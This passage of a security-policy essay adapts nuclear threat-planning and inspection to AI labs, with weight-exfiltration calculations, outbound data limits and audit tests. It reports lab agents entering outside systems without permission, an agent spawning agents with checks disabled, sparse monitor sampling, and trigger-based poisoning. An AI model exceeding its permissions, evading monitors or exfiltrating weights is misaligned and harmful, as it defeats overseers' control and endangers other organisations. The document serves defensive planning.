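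Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that some methods, such as using exposed passwords and tricking employees, would work even for amateurs. So a lab that plans for a strong attacker must also prevent simple mistakes. The experts' ratings are judgments, not counts of thefts, so they are better evidence about which methods to consider than about how often each succeeds.

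### How quickly a statement goes out of date

AI can change attackers' capabilities within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned a randomised trial of whether AI helped less skilled people carry out cyber attacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AI produced no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

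Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026). They compared people with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks themselves. They found that by April 2026, AI had made offensive cyber capabilities available to far more people than the models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise.

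In January, a lab relying on the trial could reasonably have assumed that an amateur with an AI model still had only an amateur's abilities. By June that assumption was no longer safe. One study tested people with AI assistance and the other tested agents, so they do not measure the same thing. Success in a set challenge also does not show that a beginner could steal weights from a well-defended lab. But the change was fast enough that the IAEA's suggested review interval of 12 to 18 months seems too long for an AI lab.

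Evidence from real misuse supports this. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported, based on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The company can examine misuse of its own models closely, but its cases may not represent attackers who use other models.

Strong attackers are also becoming harder to tell from weak ones by their methods. Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers had stood out by using AI for demanding work, such as moving through a network after breaking in, but others were starting to do the same. A more durable sign was whether attackers had built software that let a model carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

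Sulmeyer (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has historically helped limit sophisticated attacks at scale. That limit weakens if agents can do some of the experts' work. If ten criminals with AI agents can do what 100 experienced people could do in 2024, their operation is comparable to the 100-person team in category 4. RAND's examples of who belongs in that category would then no longer be useful, though the category itself would be.

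The wording also leaves open whether the 100 people have AI agents. If they do, the category becomes harder to defend against with each new model, even though its text stays the same. A statement should therefore give a date for the tools it assumes.

### Whether to list a lab's own models

In 2026, AI labs reported that their own agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems. No outsider had to break into the lab to start these intrusions. They raise the question of whether an adversary statement should include the lab's own models.

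One objection to treating an AI model as an adversary is that adversaries have intentions, and it is unclear whether a model does. The IAEA's method screens out anyone with neither motive nor intention. A lab also has more control over its models than over a foreign spy, since it can retrain them or shut them down. On this view, an agent that leaves its test environment is a safety failure, like a faulty valve, and belongs in a separate programme.

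A lab needs many of the same protections whatever causes an AI agent to act harmfully. An agent with a password and a network connection can copy files whether it is pursuing its own goal, misunderstanding an instruction or following one that an outsider has hidden in a document. The IAEA already accepts that an insider can be unwitting. Anthropic's current policy also counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor.

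Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two further ways a model could help an attacker. A coding assistant with broad access might reveal secret techniques to an employee not authorised to see them. An attacker could also tamper with training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when given a certain trigger.

It therefore makes sense to list the lab's models as insiders and describe their access without claiming that they have intentions. RAND's team sizes help little here because a lab may run thousands of copies of one model. The number of copies, their permissions and their outside connections are more informative.

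The incidents also show that attacks can start inside the lab and harm other organisations. The NRC's DBT describes people who attack the plant, but not plant equipment that attacks other organisations. An AI lab's statement has to cover both attacks on the lab and attacks that start inside it. It should also allow for another lab's agent breaking in without anyone ordering it to.

### An illustrative statement

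The statement below is an example for a fictional lab, and no lab or regulator has adopted it. It describes the attacker and leaves the choice of defences to the lab.

| Attribute | What the lab must assume |
|---|---|
| Harms to prevent | Copying or secretly altering the weights of its most capable models; unauthorised use of a model without its safeguards; unauthorised entry into outside systems by the lab's agents |
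| Outside attacker | A team as capable as 100 experienced hackers, spies and other specialists, spending up to a year and $10 million on this operation |
| Sponsor | Anyone, including a foreign government |
| Knowledge | The design of the lab's network and the names of staff who can reach the weights |
| Tools | Any tool on sale or publicly available on the issue date, including AI agents, and tools the team can build itself |
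| Unknown flaws | Two flaws, in products from different suppliers, that neither the suppliers nor the lab knows about |
| Early access | Undetected control of one employee's laptop when the operation begins |
| Knowing insider | One employee or contractor with a researcher's normal access, possibly hired under a false identity |
| Unwitting insiders | Any number of staff who open a malicious file or reveal a password by mistake |
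| Supply chain | Malicious code in one supplier's product or update |
| The lab's own models | Any action that a model's permissions and connections allow, by every running copy at once, with or without an outsider's influence |
| Other targets | Simultaneous attacks on other labs and on shared suppliers |
| Above the limit | For operations beyond these resources and for military attack, the government has the main responsibility. The lab keeps its defences working and reports what it finds |
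| Issue and expiry | Issued January 1, 2027. Expires June 30, 2027, unless the responsible officials review and renew it |

Any of these events would require a review within 14 days:

- An AI model completes an attack in a test that officials had thought only a team of experts could carry out.
- Someone steals weights from any major lab, or gains unauthorised use of one of its restricted models.
- A lab's agent enters a system it has no permission to use.
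- An intelligence agency warns of a stronger or more determined attacker.
- The lab trains a much more capable model, or moves its weights to a different kind of data centre.

The outside attacker comes from RAND's category 4. Planning for category 5 would offer more protection, but it might require the lab to isolate its models so thoroughly that it could no longer sell access to them. Choosing category 4 is a judgement about cost and risk, and a government might reasonably choose differently for a model that would be very dangerous if stolen. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its May security goals that it might one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers.

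The time limit gives engineers a figure to design against, which the NRC's public text on cyber attack does not. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. An attacker with a year would have to copy about 5.5 gigabytes a day. If the lab could reliably limit unnoticed outbound traffic from the system that holds the weights to less than one gigabyte a day, copying the whole file would take more than five years. The lab would need a stricter limit if the attacker could compress the file or use only part of it. It would also have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

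The number of unknown flaws also affects the design. With two flaws, the attacker could get through two barriers from different suppliers, so the lab would need another obstacle or an alarm that did not depend on either product. No published evidence shows that two is the right number, but stating a number lets reviewers test a design against it and argue for a different number.

The insider who uses a false identity has a precedent. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes operatives who used AI to create false personas and disguise themselves in video interviews. They then used coding assistants to do three or four remote jobs at once. A lab that checks identities only by video could hire such a person.

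Publishing the statement would tell attackers roughly what the lab has prepared for. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details partly for this reason, much as the NRC keeps its adversary documents secret. The lab could withhold the number of flaws and the assumed early access but publish the team size, budget, time limit and expiry date. A foreign intelligence service already knows its own budget, so these details would help it less than a network diagram would. Publishing them would also let outsiders see how strong an attacker the lab had chosen to prepare for, and whether it had let the statement expire.

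## Scoping, controls and inspection at an AI lab

After a lab decides which attacker to prepare for, it has to decide which systems to protect, how to protect them and how the protections will be checked. Nuclear licensees have already worked through these tasks, and a hypothetical example can show how much of their experience applies to an AI lab.

The lab has one model worth stealing, whose weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. It trains the model in its own data centre and serves customers from there and from two cloud companies' data centres. Its 200 researchers use AI agents to write code, and outside contractors rate the model's answers. The lab assumes it faces the attacker described in the illustrative adversary statement, a team as capable as 100 specialists with a year and $10 million to spend.

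### From functions to systems

A nuclear licensee starts from the functions it must protect and traces the equipment that performs, supports or connects to them. The lab can do the same with four functions.

| Function | Systems that perform it | Connected systems that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Storage servers, backups, encryption keys | Old copies in researchers' folders; tools for repairing the servers |
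| Training the model | Training computers, job scheduler, training code | Data suppliers; agents that can edit the code |
| Serving the model | Computers at the lab and at both cloud companies | The contractors' rating platform; outside testers' computers |
| Granting access | Login system, tool for approving requests | The help desk that resets passwords; records of who still works there |

Anthropic overlooked the kind of system listed in the last column. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against dangerous biological requests did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider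 our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Its review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that it was more likely than previously thought to have other gaps it did not know about.

That is direct evidence that a lab can miss an important system, much as nuclear licensees missed test equipment. The claim that a lab's list grows faster than a plant's rests partly on inference. A pump controller may stay in the same cabinet for 20 years. If each of the lab's 200 researchers copied a model to a new location every week and deleted the copy after four weeks, about 800 copies would exist at any time. The lab would create 10,400 copies a year, and every copy on a three-month-old list would already be gone.

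Research and production are also connected. A researcher testing a faster way to serve the model may share storage and logins with the customer-facing service, so one stolen password could give access to both. Each new data centre adds more routes into the lab's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic was serving its main models directly and through three cloud platforms. It expects the number of routes to grow as it adds computers at suppliers whose security varies, according to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

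Agents can add to the list without anyone deciding to. The same commentary describes an agent at Anthropic that followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The company's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and staff discovered them only because one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

A lab therefore can't rely on listing devices one by one. It could instead draw a boundary around the weights and require everything that uses them to run inside it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for RAND's highest security level, proposes such a boundary. Training, serving, fine-tuning and research that examines a model's internal workings would all take place inside "Weight Enclaves", which run only approved software. The lab would still have to search for copies outside the boundary, but it could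 treat any copy it found there as a violation instead of adding it to a list.

### Where a consequence class would cut the list

The nuclear industry reduced its work by sorting devices by the harm an attack on them could cause. A lab can begin by sorting its models. In February 2026, Anthropic required its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the less capable Haiku 4.5. If 80 of the hypothetical lab's 800 model copies were of its most capable model, sorting would remove the other 720 from the strictest class.

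The lab then has to classify the systems around those copies of the weights. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) classes the theft or malicious modification of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A regulator could put a system in the top class if compromising it would let an attacker do either. That class would include the storage servers, and also the training code, because an attacker could use it to alter the model. It would not include the payroll system unless payroll records controlled who could log in.

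This test alone would put the contractors' rating platform in the lowest class, since nobody could copy the weights through it. But people could use the model there without its safeguards, so the top class also has to cover systems that allow this.

A nuclear licensee can use lighter protection for a device if staff would notice a compromise and compensate before it caused harm. This approach works badly for model weights because a lab cannot compensate once a thief has the whole file. A lab could use the lighter protection only where copying the file would take longer than noticing and stopping the theft.

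### Limiting how fast data can leave

To deal with that race between copying and detection, a regulator could prescribe a control, such as "no more than 120 gigabytes a day may leave the systems that hold the weights". It could instead set an outcome, such as "the lab must stop any theft before the thief has a usable copy".

Both depend on a principle that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that over its network, whatever flaw they used. A limit therefore protects against flaws nobody has discovered, provided the attacker cannot change it, which is why Thiergart and colleagues would enforce it in hardware.

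The lab needs to let customers' answers out. Suppose customers receive 20 billion words a day, at six bytes a word. That comes to 120 gigabytes a day, or about 11 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. The shortest possible copying time is:

Copying time in days = size of the file in gigabytes ÷ gigabytes allowed out per day

For the full file, this gives 2,000 ÷ 120, or about 17 days. The lab could lower the limit by compressing the answers before they leave, since text compresses well. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an attacker may also be able to compress the weights considerably. The table assumes that the lab can compress its text to a fifth of its size and the attacker can compress the weights to a quarter of theirs.

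| Daily limit | Full file, 2,000 GB | Compressed file, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 120 GB: all answers as plain text | 17 days | 4 days |
| 24 GB: all answers compressed | 83 days | 21 days |
| 1 GB: a research system with no customers | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |

These are minimum times, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and customers would complain at once. A patient thief might use only 5 per cent of the allowance. At the 120-gigabyte limit, copying the full file would then take 333 days, which is within the year the adversary statement allows. At the 24-gigabyte limit, the full file would take more than four and a half years and the compressed one 417 days, both longer than the statement allows.

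The result also depends on scoping. A limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024). If the lab gave each of its three sites the full 120 gigabytes, an attacker inside all three could copy the whole file in under six days by taking a third from each.

The prescribed limit is easier to inspect, because an auditor can read the setting on each connection. But if the lab's next model takes up only 1,000 gigabytes, copying it takes half as long and the lab still complies. The outcome rule would require the lab to lower its limit, but the lab would have to defend its assumptions about compression and detection, which experts could dispute.

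Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific required controls, which the company later found "overly rigid". That is one company's opinion of a rule it wrote for itself, and companies have an interest in flexibility. Anthropic's experience also gives some support to specific controls. When it introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025, it had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

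A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum copying time and requiring the lab to put the resulting limit in its security plan. The lab would have to repeat the calculation whenever it trained a new model, added a site or learned of a better way to compress weights. An auditor would then have a definite, up-to-date number to check.

### What isolation offers a lab

A nuclear plant's one-way device lets data out but not in. This stops an attacker from sending commands to a pump over that connection, but it would not stop a thief from sending model weights out of a lab. A lab could reverse the device so that code and training data came in and nothing left, but then the lab could not send customers any answers.

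Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by designing for a different kind of lab. Their network has no outside connection and no part the public can reach. They expect its main user to be a lab that has almost fully automated its research and earns more from that research than from customers. The design would still heavily restrict such a lab. Each enclave has to stay in one building, and staff must use encrypted disks to carry any transfer above the outbound limit. These requirements might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

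Evidence from labs is mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and run tasks in it to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not publish the result. The work concentrated on the computing environment, and Anthropic had not built matching physical security. It also planned to put some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

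A lab that serves customers can still copy part of the nuclear design. It could isolate an unreleased model used to automate research, and sell access to a weaker one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another arrangement, in which the most capable model sends very short answers to a less capable model outside, which writes the full text for the customer. The invented lab could then set a much lower limit around the weights it most needs to protect. Customers might get worse answers, so the lab would have to test whether they were good enough to sell.

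### What an auditor would check

Illinois has passed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires an audit if a developer of the most capable models earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

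One of those duties is to write, publish and carry out a safety framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover cyber security, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor would therefore judge the lab partly against its own commitments, as NRC inspectors judge a licensee against its cyber security plan. If the invented lab promised only to "limit outgoing data", a limit of 1,200 gigabytes a day might pass the audit.

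Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is supposed to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that had little in common.

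At the invented lab, an auditor could check each part of the protection in two ways.

| Question | Check of compliance | Test of results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lab know where its weights are? | Compare its inventory with its network plan | Search randomly chosen storage for unlisted copies |
| Does the limit on outgoing data work? | Read the setting on every connection | Try to send out a decoy file and record how much leaves |
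| Would staff notice a theft? | Confirm that the alarms are on and somebody is on duty | Time how long staff take to stop the decoy |
| Do changes weaken the protection? | Read the approvals for recent changes | Repeat the decoy test after a major change |

Thiergart and colleagues' draft includes regular tests of this kind and lets each lab decide how often to hold them.

### Three lessons from the nuclear inspections

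Before the first audit, officials should publish how auditors will judge each control. The NRC did not do this in enough detail, and its Inspector General found in 2026 that inspectors and licensees disagreed about what was good enough. An auditor and the lab might similarly disagree about whether a copying time of 17 days was acceptable. Illinois could publish worked examples, such as a limit that fails because it omits one cloud company. This lesson is an inference from nuclear plants, because no one has yet done an audit under the Illinois law.

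Auditors also need training before they start. The NRC began inspecting while it was still short of cyber specialists, and Illinois has until 2028 to avoid the same mistake. Reviews at AI labs offer some evidence that expertise matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used confidential material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed the problem. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to the commentary on the August report. Neither case shows how much training an average auditor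 needs.

The auditor must also be willing to report bad news about the company that pays it. NRC inspectors work for the government, whereas under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested a review by mid-August. Anthropic also planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how to pay evaluators who work inside a lab and protect their independence.

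The evidence from labs best supports the third lesson, which is to measure results as well as compliance. Anthropic had monitoring in place when its models attacked outside systems during tests, and an auditor who asked whether it monitored its models would have been told that it did. But according to the commentary, those incidents all occurred in a category of traffic of which Anthropic checked only 0.2 per cent. If the monitor picked requests at random, it would have had only an 18 per cent chance of examining any part of an incident with 100 requests (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

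Detection times show the same weakness. The earliest incident in Anthropic's first disclosure went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that found a January incident only in August. If the invented lab took three months to notice a theft, the thief would finish copying before then, even at the table's 83 days. These incidents involved models misbehaving in outside test environments, though, and a meter on a network connection might raise an alarm much sooner. The lab would need a test such as the decoy file to find out.

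### Objections and replies

A nuclear plant can review every change to a controller in advance, but a lab that reviewed every change to its research code would get almost no research done. Some people at labs would therefore object that their systems change too fast for this kind of regulation. The objection is right about lists of devices and reviews of every change, but it is weaker against a limit at the boundary, which stays in force however often researchers change the code inside. The lab would need to review only changes that affected the boundary, such as a new site or a new outgoing connection.

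Labs can also delay training when they think the reason is good enough. Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model* (2026). One voluntary delay does not show that a lab could accept frequent delays or that its competitors would also wait.

Another objection is that lists encourage companies to do only what is listed and stop thinking about attackers. Nuclear experience supports this concern, since licensees spent much effort documenting controls for minor devices. A lab could likewise set its limit at 120 gigabytes, pass every audit and never ask whether 17 days was long enough.

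But some serious failures are simple enough to catch with a checklist. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on its feedback platforms, and an auditor whose checklist included those platforms could have discovered this by sending one forbidden request. The better response to box-ticking is to keep the list short and test each item. For the invented lab, the list might contain only the outbound limit, a second person's approval for access to the weights, a search for stray copies, and a check that the safeguards and their logs work wherever people can use the model.
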